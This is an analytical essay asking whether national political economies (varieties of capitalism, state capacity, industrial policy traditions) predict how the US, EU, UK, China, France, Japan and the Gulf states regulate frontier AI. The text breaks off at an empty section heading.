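# Do National Political Economies Predict How Countries Will Regulate Frontier AI?

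## What is being predicted, and what would count as a prediction?

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws, agreements and official guidance that governments apply to the most capable AI models. Most of it is only a few years old. Scholars of comparative political economy sort countries by how their firms coordinate, how capable their states are and how their governments promote industry. They have long used these differences to explain why rich countries train workers, set wages and fund new technology in different ways. Whether theories based on these differences also predict the rules for frontier AI is an open question. Answering it requires first deciding what the theories are supposed to predict and what would count as a wrong prediction. The answer has to cover at least the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, China, France, Japan and the Gulf states.

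### The models and the countries that build them

General-purpose AI (GPAI) means AI models that can perform many different tasks and serve as the base for other systems. The same model can summarise a contract, translate it and write computer code, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Frontier AI is the part of GPAI at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be an ordinary GPAI model today, even if it is unchanged. Lawmakers need something easier to measure than capability, so both the EU and California use the computing power used in training as a stand-in. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets out California's definition, which adds a computing threshold to a general description of GPAI.

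A model is also different from a system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI made by combining models with a chat interface, web access and other parts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The difference matters legally because a duty attached to a model falls on the company that developed it, while a duty attached to a system can reach a business that only adapted or deployed it (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

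Few companies can afford to work at the frontier. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars for data, specialised staff and computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. The gap in private investment is even wider. In 2025, private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web (2026).

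The gap in output is smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France and the UK. Industry produced more than 90 percent of the year's notable models. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier" because it also includes models chosen for their historical significance or citations, so the count probably overstates the frontier output of the countries with the fewest models.

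This sets the US and Chinese governments apart, because the developers' head offices, engineers and largest data centres are mostly within their jurisdiction. A rule that slows those companies therefore slows a domestic industry. Other governments must deal with models built abroad by companies that, in the words of Schwab and colleagues, they "cannot license or tax". That somewhat overstates their weakness, since a government with a large market can set conditions for entering it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the EU's rules apply to any company that places a GPAI model on the European market, wherever that company is based. However, a company can avoid such conditions by choosing not to sell there.

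A few countries are hard to classify as hosts or non-hosts. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, and both companies train GPAI models, but Schwab and colleagues judged in July 2026, based on estimates of training compute, that neither had reached the frontier. They also list the UK among the countries with no frontier developer. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so that classification makes sense only if developers are classified by their parent company's nationality.

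### Five questions about a rule

Ministers and journalists often call a country's AI rules "strict" or "light-touch". *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI laws, argues that people use even the phrase "AI regulation" for things as different as the UK's 2023 "pro-innovation approach", which contains no legal requirements, and the EU AI Act, which carries financial penalties. Five questions capture most of the differences that these labels leave out.

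1. Is the rule binding?
2. Does it fall on the developer?
3. Does it apply before release?
4. Who checks compliance?
5. Can anyone stop a model?

A binding rule is a legal duty in force whose breach has a legal consequence, so a bill still before a parliament does not count. Soft law consists of guidance, codes or commitments that create no directly enforceable duty, though firms may still obey them. One example is the accord that the heads of major AI companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026, in which they pledged independent audits and board-level oversight of their most advanced models. According to eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026), an Agence France-Presse explainer, the accord has no penalties, and President Trump called it "morally binding".

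A developer duty is a rule that falls on the company that builds a model, not on those who use or deploy it. The EU's duties for general-purpose AI fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. California's statute, SB 53, requires developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the statute also sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents. Many other binding rules don't apply to the developer. One Brazilian electoral rule from 2026, for instance, covers whoever distributes synthetic campaign material but not the company whose model produced it.

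Timing matters because a developer largely settles what a model can do during training. If the company then publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download them and regulators cannot recall them. Even so, Schwab and colleagues found that fewer than one in three of the provisions on assessing large-scale risk apply before a model's release. The EU's AI Act generally does not cover research and development before a model goes on the market, but a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the computing threshold, and must assess risks that arise from development itself. In the United States, a presidential order of June 2026 created a scheme that applies before release but is voluntary. eNCA reports that developers can let officials see their strongest models up to 30 days early.

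The last two questions are who checks a model once a rule is written, and who can stop it. A developer may check its own work, hire an auditor or open its model to a public body. Self-checking is common. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected require anyone to send the result to a named authority, so in most cases the analysis can stay inside the organisation that produced it. According to the same study, almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions lacks the power to delay a model's release or order its withdrawal, even if it finds the model dangerous. That power may, however, sit in a telecommunications or national security law that never mentions AI, and a search confined to AI statutes would miss it.

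Norland and Estmark are invented countries. Norland has an AI statute that requires developers to publish a safety plan and report accidents or face heavy fines. The duties begin at release, the companies assess themselves, and no official can block a model. Estmark has no AI statute. By custom, its developers give each new model to a government laboratory for testing two months before release, and an old communications law allows a minister to shut down any digital service that threatens public safety. Norland is stricter on binding developer duties, but Estmark is stricter on testing before release and on the power to stop a model.

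A scholar who expected Norland to be the stricter country can cite the fines and claim to be right, and a rival who expected the opposite can do the same by citing the minister. To make a usable prediction, a scholar therefore has to specify which question it answers. Adding the five answers into a single score would not help, since Norland and Estmark might well get the same total.

### Prediction and labelling

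A theory predicts a rule only if someone could have used it to write down an answer before knowing the rules, and that answer could have been wrong. An observer who reads the rules, labels the country to fit them and then treats the label as the reason for the rules is not making a prediction. The eNCA article sorts the United States, China and the EU into three "paths", which is a fair way to organise the news. But the European path can't explain why the EU regulates as it does, because it is only a description of how the EU regulates.

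The label "market-led" fits all four of the following changes in American policy. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results with the government. Trump scrapped the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The voluntary access scheme followed in June 2026 and the White House accord in September. Even Biden's order is consistent with the label, because it did not require developers to hold a licence to operate. Since the label ruled out none of these events, it should not be credited with predicting any of them.

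The episode also shows a limit of the serious theories. The structure of the American economy did not change between October 2023 and January 2025, so it cannot by itself explain why policy reversed. At best, economic structure can predict the range of policies that governments might adopt.

Hindsight is one remaining complication. Anyone who derives predictions at the end of 2026 already knows many of the rules, and may unintentionally choose premises that lead to them. Using theories that political scientists wrote before frontier models existed, and settling on predictions before checking the record, reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

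Some predictions are also too easy. Schwab and colleagues found binding law on the assessment of large-scale AI risks in only four of their twenty jurisdictions: the EU, South Korea, Brazil and Australia. A forecaster with no theory who predicted no binding law in all twenty would have been right about sixteen. A theory of political economy has to beat that score, which requires correctly identifying some of the four.

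### Seven governments and many theories

Seven governments are a very small sample, and many factors could explain what they do. These include the type of economy, the party in power, the legal tradition, the presence of a frontier developer and dependence on an ally.

When many theories are tested on several questions, one can easily fit perfectly by chance, and a reader who saw only that theory would be impressed by it. Suppose all five questions have yes-or-no answers and a separate coin toss decides each of the seven governments' answers. Each question then has 128 possible patterns of answers. A theory that sorts the governments into two groups fits two of those patterns perfectly, since either group might be the one that answers yes. Ten theories with ten different sortings fit 20 of the 128, or about 16 percent. Over five questions, the chance that at least one theory perfectly fits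 the answers to at least one question is 57 percent.

Larger samples help, but they also have problems. Schwab and colleagues chose their twenty jurisdictions deliberately rather than at random, and they warn against generalising from the sample. They also left out the United States and China, which host nearly all frontier developers.

Comparing countries with the same type of economy is a useful check because the result can clearly contradict a theory. Scholars class both the United States and the United Kingdom as liberal market economies, meaning that their firms coordinate mainly through markets and contracts. If the type of economy settles whether developers face binding duties, the two countries should give the same answer, and the type cannot explain any difference between them. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since the two also share a language, a common-law tradition and a military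 alliance. Disagreement would not prove that the type of economy has no influence. The United States hosts most of the world's frontier developers and the United Kingdom, on the usual count, hosts none, which alone might make their rules differ even if the type of economy pushed both in the same direction. One such pair might therefore not refute a theory that claims only a tendency, though a run of them probably would.

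The EU is hard to fit into this kind of comparison because it makes laws but is not a national economy. Firms coordinate in different ways across its 27 member states, and its laws come out of bargaining among the members' governments, the European Parliament and the Commission. Classifying the EU as one type of economy treats some of its members as representative of all of them.

France raises a related difficulty because it has its own economic institutions but is also subject to EU law. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it takes effect in member states without national legislation (EU-OSHA, 2024). French institutions may explain what the French government argued for in Brussels, or what it has added at home, but the Act would bind developers selling in France whatever kind of economy France had. Schwab and colleagues therefore record domestic and European rules separately for France and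 Germany, to show "what each has authored rather than inherited". A researcher who instead counted the EU, France and Germany as three governments with the same binding duties would count one law three times.

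## Why might liberal and coordinated market economies regulate AI differently?

The division of rich economies into liberal and coordinated types comes from Hall and Soskice's *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism* (2001). Their theory is about how companies raise money, train workers and deal with one another. It does not cover how governments control a dangerous technology. To predict frontier AI regulation from it, one has to add a premise, and two reasonable premises lead to opposite predictions.

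### A theory about firms

Earlier scholars of comparative capitalism had mostly put the state or the trade unions at the centre. Hall and Soskice put the firm there, because they think companies do most of the adjusting when technology or competition changes. On their account a firm is only as capable as its relationships. It needs workers who share what they know, investors who will wait for a return and suppliers who keep its secrets, and any of these can let it down. They group the resulting problems into five spheres:

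- industrial relations, where firms bargain over wages and working conditions;
- vocational training and education, where firms need skilled workers but fear that rivals will hire them away;
- corporate governance, where firms seek finance and investors seek assurance;
- relations with other firms, including joint research and technical standards;
- relations with the firm's own employees, whose cooperation and knowledge it needs.

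In a liberal market economy (LME), firms handle these problems mainly through competition, formal contracts and management hierarchy. In a coordinated market economy (CME), they depend more on associations, long-term ties and negotiation. The two types are ends of a spectrum, and firms everywhere use both sets of methods to some degree.

For example, a German engineering company that trains an apprentice may lose them to a competitor that trained nobody. Employers' associations and unions reduce this risk by pressing large firms to take apprentices, agreeing on skill categories for the whole industry and setting similar wages for similar skills, so that competitors gain less by poaching. American companies lack this protection, so they leave most training to schools and colleges. In-house, they mostly teach skills that staff could use elsewhere.

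These arrangements are complementary, meaning that the presence of one raises the returns from another. German investors who know a company from the inside will fund it through a bad year, which lets it keep its skilled workers and makes long apprenticeships worthwhile. An American company whose funding depends on how investors judge its current profits may have to cut costs fast, and easy hiring and firing lets it do so. Countries should therefore tend to have one set of institutions or the other across all five spheres. Hall and Gingerich, in *Varieties of Capitalism and Institutional Complementarities in the Political Economy*, later tested this with indices of coordination for the OECD economies and reported faster growth where the institutions matched. Their growth finding has no direct bearing on how governments regulate.

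The theory's account of innovation is its most relevant part for AI. Hall and Soskice distinguish radical innovation, which means entirely new products or major changes in production, from incremental innovation, which means steady small improvements. They argue that LMEs are better at radical innovation, in fields such as software, because firms can hire specialists for a new product line and dismiss them if it fails, and venture capital lets scientists take their own ideas to market. They expect CMEs to be better at incremental innovation, in products such as machine tools and engines, because skilled workers with secure jobs suggest improvements. As evidence, they compare German and American patents in thirty classes of technology in 1983–84 and 1993–94. Germany specialised in fields such as mechanical engineering and transport, the United States in fields such as biotechnology and semiconductors,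 and their patterns of specialisation were almost opposite.

But two countries are weak evidence for a claim about two types of economy, since the United States is unusual in many ways besides its labour market. *Changes in varieties of capitalism within the OECD between 2010 and 2020* (2025) describes the innovation results as controversial and notes that Soskice later concluded that the United States did not belong in the liberal group. This is a problem for the theory, which used the United States as its model of a liberal economy.

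The original classification covers the large OECD countries. Hall and Soskice list six as liberal (the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Ireland) and ten as coordinated (Germany, Japan, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland and Austria). They leave France, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece and Turkey in "more ambiguous positions", perhaps as a separate Mediterranean type. The scheme therefore firmly classifies only three of the seven governments considered here (the United States, Britain and Japan). France is ambiguous, the EU contains economies of every kind on the list, and China and the Gulf states are not on it.

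### Opposite predictions from the same theory

A bridging assumption is an extra premise that connects a theory about economies or states to a prediction about AI rules. The most obvious one here, the constraint assumption, is that coordinated economies accept more constraint on business, so their governments will place binding duties on AI developers while liberal governments will avoid doing so.

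Hall and Soskice provide some support for the idea that liberal and coordinated market economies regulate differently. In Germany, elected works councils have authority over layoffs, and industry-wide wage agreements bind the members of employers' associations. Hall and Soskice also report that deregulation went far in the liberal economies but much less far in northern Europe and east Asia. They attribute this to the interests of firms, because companies that compete through the market gain from freer markets, whereas companies that have invested in long-term relationships want to keep the rules that protect those relationships.

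But that only explains why firms defend old rules. A German manufacturer has built its business around the training system, but it has no comparable stake in a new safety law for AI models. It might well oppose one that raised the price of the models it buys.

In *Freer Markets, More Rules* (1996), Vogel found that the regulatory reforms of the 1980s and 1990s liberalised markets and added rules at the same time, in ways that differed markedly from country to country. This contradicts the constraint assumption, which also treats a freer market as one with fewer rules. When a government ends a telephone monopoly, for example, a new company can compete only if its customers can call the old company's customers, so somebody has to write and enforce a rule about connecting the networks.

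*Freer Markets, More Rules* mainly covers telecommunications and finance in the United Kingdom, a liberal economy, and Japan, a coordinated one, and both countries added rules. Schneiberg and Bartley (2008), in a review of research on regulation, treated the joint growth of markets and rules as a central tendency of the new century. This is consistent with the pattern of deregulation that Hall and Soskice describe, citing Vogel. Hall and Soskice use "deregulation" for policies that remove limits on competition or sharpen market incentives, and a country can adopt many such policies and still write strict safety rules.

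The opposite prediction, that binding AI rules will appear in liberal economies, starts from differences in law. Firms in liberal economies rely on detailed written contracts, which American courts interpret strictly. German courts allow unusually open-ended contracts between firms if they rest on the standards of the relevant industry association. Associations in coordinated economies also help run public policy, because companies will give them private information that they would not trust to a government. Liberal economies usually lack associations strong enough to do this. One could reasonably assume, then, that the government of a liberal economy will put AI duties in a statute and leave enforcement to the courts, while the government of a coordinated economy will rely on standards it negotiates with industry.

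Suppose the governments of a liberal and a coordinated market economy both want developers to test whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus. Under the constraint assumption, the coordinated government makes the test a legal duty, while the liberal one accepts a promise from developers to run it. Under the formal-law assumption, the liberal government passes a law requiring the test, while the coordinated one asks an industry body to agree on a test and put pressure on members who skip it. Passages from Hall and Soskice could be cited to explain whatever the two governments do.

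The formal-law assumption also has a gap. Parties to a contract choose each other and can protect their own interests, but safety rules protect people who never agreed to any contract. A method that works for joint research between two manufacturers may not satisfy voters who fear an epidemic. German coordination also relies heavily on law and public money. A coordinated government could easily pass a binding statute and let industry negotiate the details, which would make both assumptions partly right.

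If so, the type of economy may predict who writes the detailed standards and who checks compliance better than it predicts whether the duty is binding. The text gives direct reasons to expect associations to do this work in coordinated economies, and the constraint assumption does not contradict them. Even so, Japan and Germany should differ. Hall and Soskice describe German coordination as organised by industry, whereas Japanese firms cooperate mainly within families of companies, called *keiretsu*, that cut across industries. Japanese rivals in the same industry compete sharply and share little on sensitive matters. An industry-wide agreement to exchange information about dangerous model capabilities would therefore be harder to reach in Japan than the label "coordinated" suggests.

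Hall and Soskice also expect governments in international negotiations to resist rules that threaten the institutions behind their firms' competitive advantages. Applied to AI, this would make the United States protective of companies that build new models, and Germany protective of manufacturers that put models into machines. The German government could then accept duties on developers with little harm to its own industry. Like the constraint assumption, this argument implies stricter developer duties in Germany than in the United States, but it doesn't depend on tolerance of constraint. It is also hard to distinguish from the much simpler explanation that governments are lenient toward the industries they have.

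### Uber as a precedent

*Regulating Uber* (Thelen 2018) compares how the United States, Germany and Sweden responded to an earlier disruptive digital product, Uber's ride-hailing service, which was much the same in each country. Thelen gathered leading newspapers' coverage of Uber's domestic operations up to June 2016 and kept the 631 articles that dealt with regulation (358 American, 184 German and 89 Swedish). Each article was coded by hand for the issues in dispute and the actors involved. Thelen also drew on government documents and interviews with interest groups.

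American cities and states mostly loosened their taxi rules so that ordinary drivers could carry passengers in their own cars. In Germany, a March 2015 court ruling effectively banned Uber nationwide, leaving it with only limited services in Munich and Berlin. Sweden's response fell between the two. It eventually barred Uber's service with unlicensed drivers but let licensed Uber drivers continue, and a government commission proposed new equipment that would report their earnings to the tax authorities.

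The distinction between liberal and coordinated economies fits the contrast between the United States and Germany, but Germany and Sweden responded differently even though both are coordinated. Earlier taxi rules do not explain the results either. Germany and most big American cities had limited the number of taxis, while Sweden had opened its market in 1990.

Thelen argues that Uber raised different political problems in each country because national institutions differed. The German taxi trade had national associations that went to court almost at once, before Uber had many customers to defend it, and the taxi industry appears in 58 percent of the German articles. In the United States, Uber dealt with one city at a time and used its app to get passengers to lobby for it. In Sweden the fight was largely about tax. Fares went through Uber's European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the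 Swedish tax agency could not see what drivers earned. Because Swedish social benefits depend heavily on general taxation, unions, taxi companies and tax officials took the same side. Tax authorities appear in 28 percent of the Swedish articles but are not among the five most frequently mentioned actors in Germany or the United States.

The German case only partly supports Hall and Soskice. Strong associations made a quick national response possible, which is the kind of capacity Hall and Soskice attribute to coordinated economies. But the associations used it to enforce existing law in court, and nobody negotiated a standard with Uber. A forecaster who relied on the formal-law assumption would not have expected the dispute to be handled this way.

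Thelen chose the three countries because their responses differed. The comparison can therefore show that two coordinated economies may respond differently to a new technology, but not how often this happens. Newspaper coverage measures attention and is only a rough guide to influence, and there were only 89 Swedish articles. Thelen also developed the coalition explanation after the outcomes were known, so it has yet to predict a new case.

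AI also differs from Uber as a product. Uber threatened one organised trade in each city and needed drivers whom the police could stop and fine. A frontier model affects many occupations at once, and people can use it over the internet from another country. As with Uber, though, governments may not be arguing about the same thing. One country might treat a model mainly as a copyright issue while another treats it as an issue of jobs or military secrecy, and each issue would bring out different opponents.

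### Types, change and the state

Two types may be too few to explain Sweden's response to Uber. The economist Bruno Amable proposed five, which *Changes in varieties of capitalism within the OECD between 2010 and 2020* lists as market-based Anglo-Saxon, Asian, continental European, social democratic and Mediterranean. In his scheme, Germany and Sweden no longer share a type. The same review describes an "enhancing" model, marked by strong government intervention, which other scholars added to the original two. Political scientists often call France a "state-influenced market economy", where the government no longer directs industry as it did in the decades after 1945 but still strongly influences what firms do.

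Hall and Soskice anticipated part of this objection. They offered their approach as a way to compare how firms coordinate even in countries that match neither type, and used France as an example. Many French managers pass through the same elite schools and the civil service before they run companies, so they have close ties to the state and look to it for help.

Adding more types to a scheme describes economies better but makes its predictions harder to test. Under Amable's scheme, the United States and the United Kingdom still form a pair, Japan is in the Asian group, and three of the five types occur inside the EU. With so few governments to compare, a scheme that gives nearly every one its own category is hard to disprove, because it rarely predicts that two countries will regulate alike. The version with two types is therefore more useful for testing.

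Critics have also called the theory static, which Hall and Soskice dispute. They expect constant shocks from technology and trade, and expect firms and governments to respond by rebuilding whatever gave their economy its advantage. *Institutional change in varieties of capitalism*, by Hall and Thelen, acknowledges that the criticism is common and develops a fuller account of how institutions change.

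The reply is fair as a defence of the theory of economies, but it is less useful for predicting AI policy, which has moved much faster than any economic institution. According to *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, the American federal government moved away from a market-driven approach under the 2025 AI Action Plan and began to assert influence over the whole chain of AI technology. The report says the government did this in the name of winning a race with China, and that the shift brought it closer to the Chinese model. A defender could argue that the government was protecting its radical innovators, as the theory predicts, but could have argued the same if it had left them alone.

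The most important criticism of the theory for AI is probably that it neglects the state. Vogel concluded that governments themselves, far more than private interest groups, drove regulatory reform, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which policy largely follows the needs of firms. Hall and Soskice deliberately gave the state a less central role, and they make a serious argument that a government's power can be a handicap when it needs companies' private information. British governments could change policy so easily that business groups hesitated to trust them, and several schemes to reorganise industry failed as a result. The French state had trouble with projects that required firms to cooperate, partly because it lacked strong associations to run them.

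That argument works better for training schemes and joint research, where the government needs willing partners, than for an order to withdraw a dangerous model, which requires a legal power and officials able to use it. It also depends on firms being independent enough to withhold their trust, which fits China poorly. Andreas Nölke and colleagues proposed the term "state-permeated" for another type of economy. *From Models of Capitalism to Models of Regulation* (Tonev, 2024) summarises this type as one where the state holds political as well as economic control. But it is also hard to predict regulation from state control, since a government that can command its AI companies informally may have less need for published rules.

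### Tests and labels

Few works apply these types to AI regulation, and Tonev's is the most direct. It compares the US and Chinese central governments' policies on generative AI up to mid-2024, excluding military and national security policy. Tonev found that China had adopted more binding rules, while the US federal government relied on voluntary commitments and ethical principles. Tonev concludes that this difference "corresponds" to a liberal economy in the United States and a state-permeated economy in China.

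The correspondence is real, but it does not test the theory, because Tonev does not set out in advance which rules each type of economy should produce. If Congress had passed a strict AI statute in 2023, one could have called that typical of a liberal economy too, since liberal economies are said to rely on formal law. Tonev reports that several American states, including California and Colorado, had passed privacy and consumer protection laws to fill the federal gap. A reliance on formal law explains those laws better than the idea that liberal economies regulate little. China and the United States also differ in party system, legal tradition and much else, and Tonev does not weigh these differences as rival explanations. Since neither country is a coordinated market economy, the comparison cannot show whether liberal and coordinated economies regulate AI differently.

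Other studies address the question less directly. In a master's thesis, Sidorov (2023) applies the liberal and coordinated types to the United States and Germany, but asks how AI might affect jobs. Chhangani and Kumar (2025), in *What drives the divide in transatlantic AI strategy?*, attribute the split between the United States and the EU to regulatory philosophy, economic structure and geopolitical position. All three may well matter, but comparing two governments that differ in all three cannot separate their effects. Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026), in *A question of style*, compare the same two governments by their styles of regulation, using a different theory and different evidence.

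The legal scholar Anu Bradford offers a better-known set of labels. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) uses Bradford's framework to describe a market-driven American model and a Chinese model built around the party-state. Bradford's categories, like the three "paths" in the eNCA article, describe regulation. Hall and Soskice's types rest on evidence about finance, employment and relations between firms, so a researcher who has settled on a bridging assumption can use them to make predictions about AI rules that could prove wrong.

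## What do state capacity and industrial policy traditions predict?

Hall and Soskice's theory starts from the firm and does not classify China or the Gulf states. Two other bodies of research start from the state: one on state capacity, meaning a state's ability to carry out its decisions, and one on how governments promote the firms and sectors they favour.

### Two kinds of state power

*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions throughout the territory. Mann illustrates the difference with a Red Queen who can have anyone beheaded on a whim, but only if she can catch them. A modern tax office has infrastructural power because it can tax incomes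 at source almost anywhere in the country, even though it cannot punish people at will.

The two kinds of power can vary separately, which gives four types of state. Medieval European kingdoms had little of either. Ancient empires such as Rome had despotic power but limited reach. Western democracies have great reach and little despotic power. Mann calls this type bureaucratic because a bureaucracy has "a high organizational capacity, yet cannot set its own goals". Voters, companies and other groups outside the state set the goals. Mann calls states with both kinds authoritarian, and his nearest examples are Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union.

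Of the seven governments considered here, China and the Gulf monarchies seem closest to the authoritarian type. If so, their officials should be able to stop an AI model within their territory whether or not a statute mentions AI, while officials in a democracy need a legal power first. But despotic power does not guarantee good information. Mann suspects that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union gave up some reach into society in exchange for despotic power, since neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

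### How researchers measure capacity

In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman (2021) build on Mann's concept of infrastructural power. They leave out despotic power, which they regard as a feature of political regimes. They divide state capacity into extractive capacity (raising revenue), coercive capacity (keeping order and enforcing compliance) and administrative capacity (making policy, delivering services and regulating business). Some scholars add informational capacity, the ability to collect and analyse facts about society.

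Nobody can observe capacity directly, so Hanson and Sigman estimate it from 21 indicators for the years 1960 to 2015. These include tax revenue as a share of GDP, military spending, ratings of the bureaucracy and how often the country holds a census. In their main model, each indicator depends on capacity in a straight line:

x = c + λy + ε

Here x is a country's score on one indicator in one year, y is its unobserved capacity in that year, c and λ are constants specific to the indicator, and ε is error. The larger λ is, the more steeply the indicator rises with capacity. The median country has scores on 12 indicators in a given year, and a statistical model uses them to estimate the most plausible values of y.

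Hanson and Sigman also tried to estimate two or three separate dimensions, but only the model with a single dimension gave consistent results. They take this to suggest that the three parts support one another. For example, taxes pay for police and officials, who make taxes easier to collect. The resulting index correlates at 0.81 with ratings of bureaucratic quality, but at only 0.03 with the number of police officers per head. It also predicts outcomes that were not used to build it. In an earlier experiment, researchers posted ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries. Among countries with the same income per head, the share of letters returned was about 21 percentage points higher for each additional point on the index.

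The index is less informative about AI because a single number cannot identify a state that collects taxes well but employs nobody who can test a model. Brambor et al., in *The Lay of the Land*, argue for treating the state's resources separately, and they measure information capacity on its own. But their measure is based on censuses, population registers and statistical agencies, which would not help an official find out whether a model can design a virus.

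The index may also understate what the Gulf states can do. Hanson and Sigman write in *The State Capacity Dataset* that one indicator ranks states that live mainly on natural resources and other assets they control below states that tax incomes and sales. That is a reasonable measure of administrative skill, but a government with oil money may be able to pay for a data centre faster than one with an excellent tax office. The EU has no score because the index covers countries. The series stops in 2015, according to Our World in Data's *State Capacity Index* (2023), so nobody could have adjusted the scores to fit AI rules, but the index misses every public body governments have created for AI since then.

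### Ability and intention

Hanson and Sigman warn against inferring state capacity from what a government achieves, because this can confuse inability with a decision not to act. They cite Francis Fukuyama's distinction between a state's scope and its strength. The American state takes on a fairly limited range of activities, but makes and enforces law very well within that range. A lack of American AI rules would therefore not be evidence of a weak state.

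A government with high state capacity can enforce a wider range of rules, but its capacity does not determine which rules it wants, or whether it wants any. Broadstreet's *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy* similarly argues that a high-capacity state is more likely to produce the outcomes its government wants, but does not always use all of its capacity. A forecaster who knew only that Japan and France both had capable states could not predict which would place binding duties on AI developers.

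Low state capacity is more informative than high capacity because it rules out some regulatory options. A government with no one able to test a model must rely on the developer's report or on someone else's tests. The EU has no police force or army and gets most of its money from its members. We would therefore expect developers or national authorities to do much of the checking, and the EU to need its members' help to take a model off the market.

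State capacity can also grow in response to AI. *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making* (Wang, 2025) adapts Charles Tilly's argument that war drove European rulers to build tax systems and administrations. In Wang's version, the pressure comes from competition over "sovereign AI", meaning a country's ability to build AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and companies. Political leaders see rivals gaining, agree that their country must respond, and invest in the state capacity needed. Wang expects the strongest response from a dominant power with a clear challenger and from small states exposed to shifts in world politics.

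Wang compares the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore on four capacities: coercive, extractive, informational and "delivery", which roughly corresponds to administrative capacity. Wang rates the United States highest, partly because it restricted exports of advanced chips and opened federal land to AI facilities. Singapore comes next, rated "strong" on all four, although it is by far the smallest of the countries. France is rated "moderate" on delivery because its new research institutes are temporary. Brazil, which faces no serious regional rival, is rated "moderate" on everything except information.

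This order fits Wang's argument, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Wang chose four countries that had all increased their capacity, so the comparison includes no government that felt the pressure and failed to respond. All four also receive the same rating for informational capacity, the kind that probably matters most for testing models. The ratings rest largely on policies that governments adopted, so they mix ability with intention, which Hanson and Sigman warn against. Wang also counts the $500 billion Stargate project towards American extractive capacity, although OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX run it and the government did not raise the money itself.

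Even so, Wang's argument suggests how a race for AI could later make regulation easier. In 2025 France set up INESIA, an institute that evaluates AI models. A government might create such a body to keep up with its rivals and then, depending on its goals, use it to check developers.

### Sparing firms or steering them

A government's industrial policy tradition, its established way of promoting chosen firms or sectors, might supply the missing goal. Chalmers Johnson's *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982) is the classic account of one such tradition. It contrasts regulatory states such as the United States, which set the rules of competition and leave the results to the market, with developmental states such as post-war Japan, which decide what industries the country should have. Officials at Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) supported those industries with cheap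 credit and protection from imports. They also relied on "administrative guidance", requests with no legal force. Companies usually complied because the ministry controlled other things they needed. When Sumitomo Metals refused to cut its steel output in 1965, MITI threatened to limit its imports of coking coal.

French governments after 1945 directed investment more openly, through national plans, public banks and state-owned companies. Wang sees a partial return to this tradition in "geo-dirigisme", where the state directs resources into technologies it considers vital to its international position. President Macron, for example, intervened personally to help the French developer Mistral AI secure a partnership with the American chipmaker Nvidia.

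Chinese planning covers the whole economy. China's 2017 AI plan set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030, with world leadership as the final goal. According to CERRE, the government uses private firms as instruments of the plan because it thinks competition speeds up product development. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 puts more weight on spreading AI through the rest of the economy.

Gulf governments invest oil income through state-owned funds, so they can act as shareholders as well as lawmakers. MGX, one of the Stargate partners, is an Abu Dhabi state fund. Wang describes a race for AI leadership between Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are otherwise allies.

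American support has come largely through defence research and military purchasing. The internet, for instance, grew out of a Defense Department project. AI is a partial exception, since private companies have paid for most of the recent research. Britain and the EU have weaker traditions of industrial policy. Several British schemes to reorganise industry failed, as Hall and Soskice pointed out, and the EU has traditionally policed its members' subsidies rather than handing out its own.

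These traditions show which firms a government is likely to help, but predicting AI rules from them requires another bridging assumption. Two plausible assumptions conflict. One is that a government avoids burdening the firms it promotes (the sparing assumption). The other is that it attaches conditions to the money, computing power or licences it gives them (the steering assumption).

Suppose a government lends a domestic developer 10,000 advanced chips to train a new model. An official who wants to spare the company from regulation will oppose a compulsory safety test, because a three-month delay could let a foreign rival release first. Another official, who wants to steer the company, will make the test a condition of the loan, since the company needs the chips and can hardly refuse. Both officials want the company to succeed and could cite the same national strategy.

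Chinese policy towards internet companies has followed both assumptions at different times. *Digital Empires* (Bradford 2024, an excerpt from the 2023 book of that name) describes an early bargain in which the government regulated companies lightly and they monitored and controlled their users on its behalf. The government later decided that the largest companies had grown too powerful and used antitrust law against Alibaba and Tencent. According to CERRE, it has since given private firms more freedom again because it needs growth. The planning tradition lasted throughout, so it cannot by itself explain when the government changed course.

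Leverage only partly settles the conflict, because it explains when a government could steer a company but not whether it would choose to. A government can steer a company only if the company needs something it cannot easily get elsewhere. American developers can raise enormous sums privately, so public money should give Washington little influence over them, while a French developer with fewer investors would find it harder to refuse the state's conditions. Even with plenty of leverage, though, a government may prefer to spare its national champion from regulation.

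### Bradford's three empires and CERRE's map

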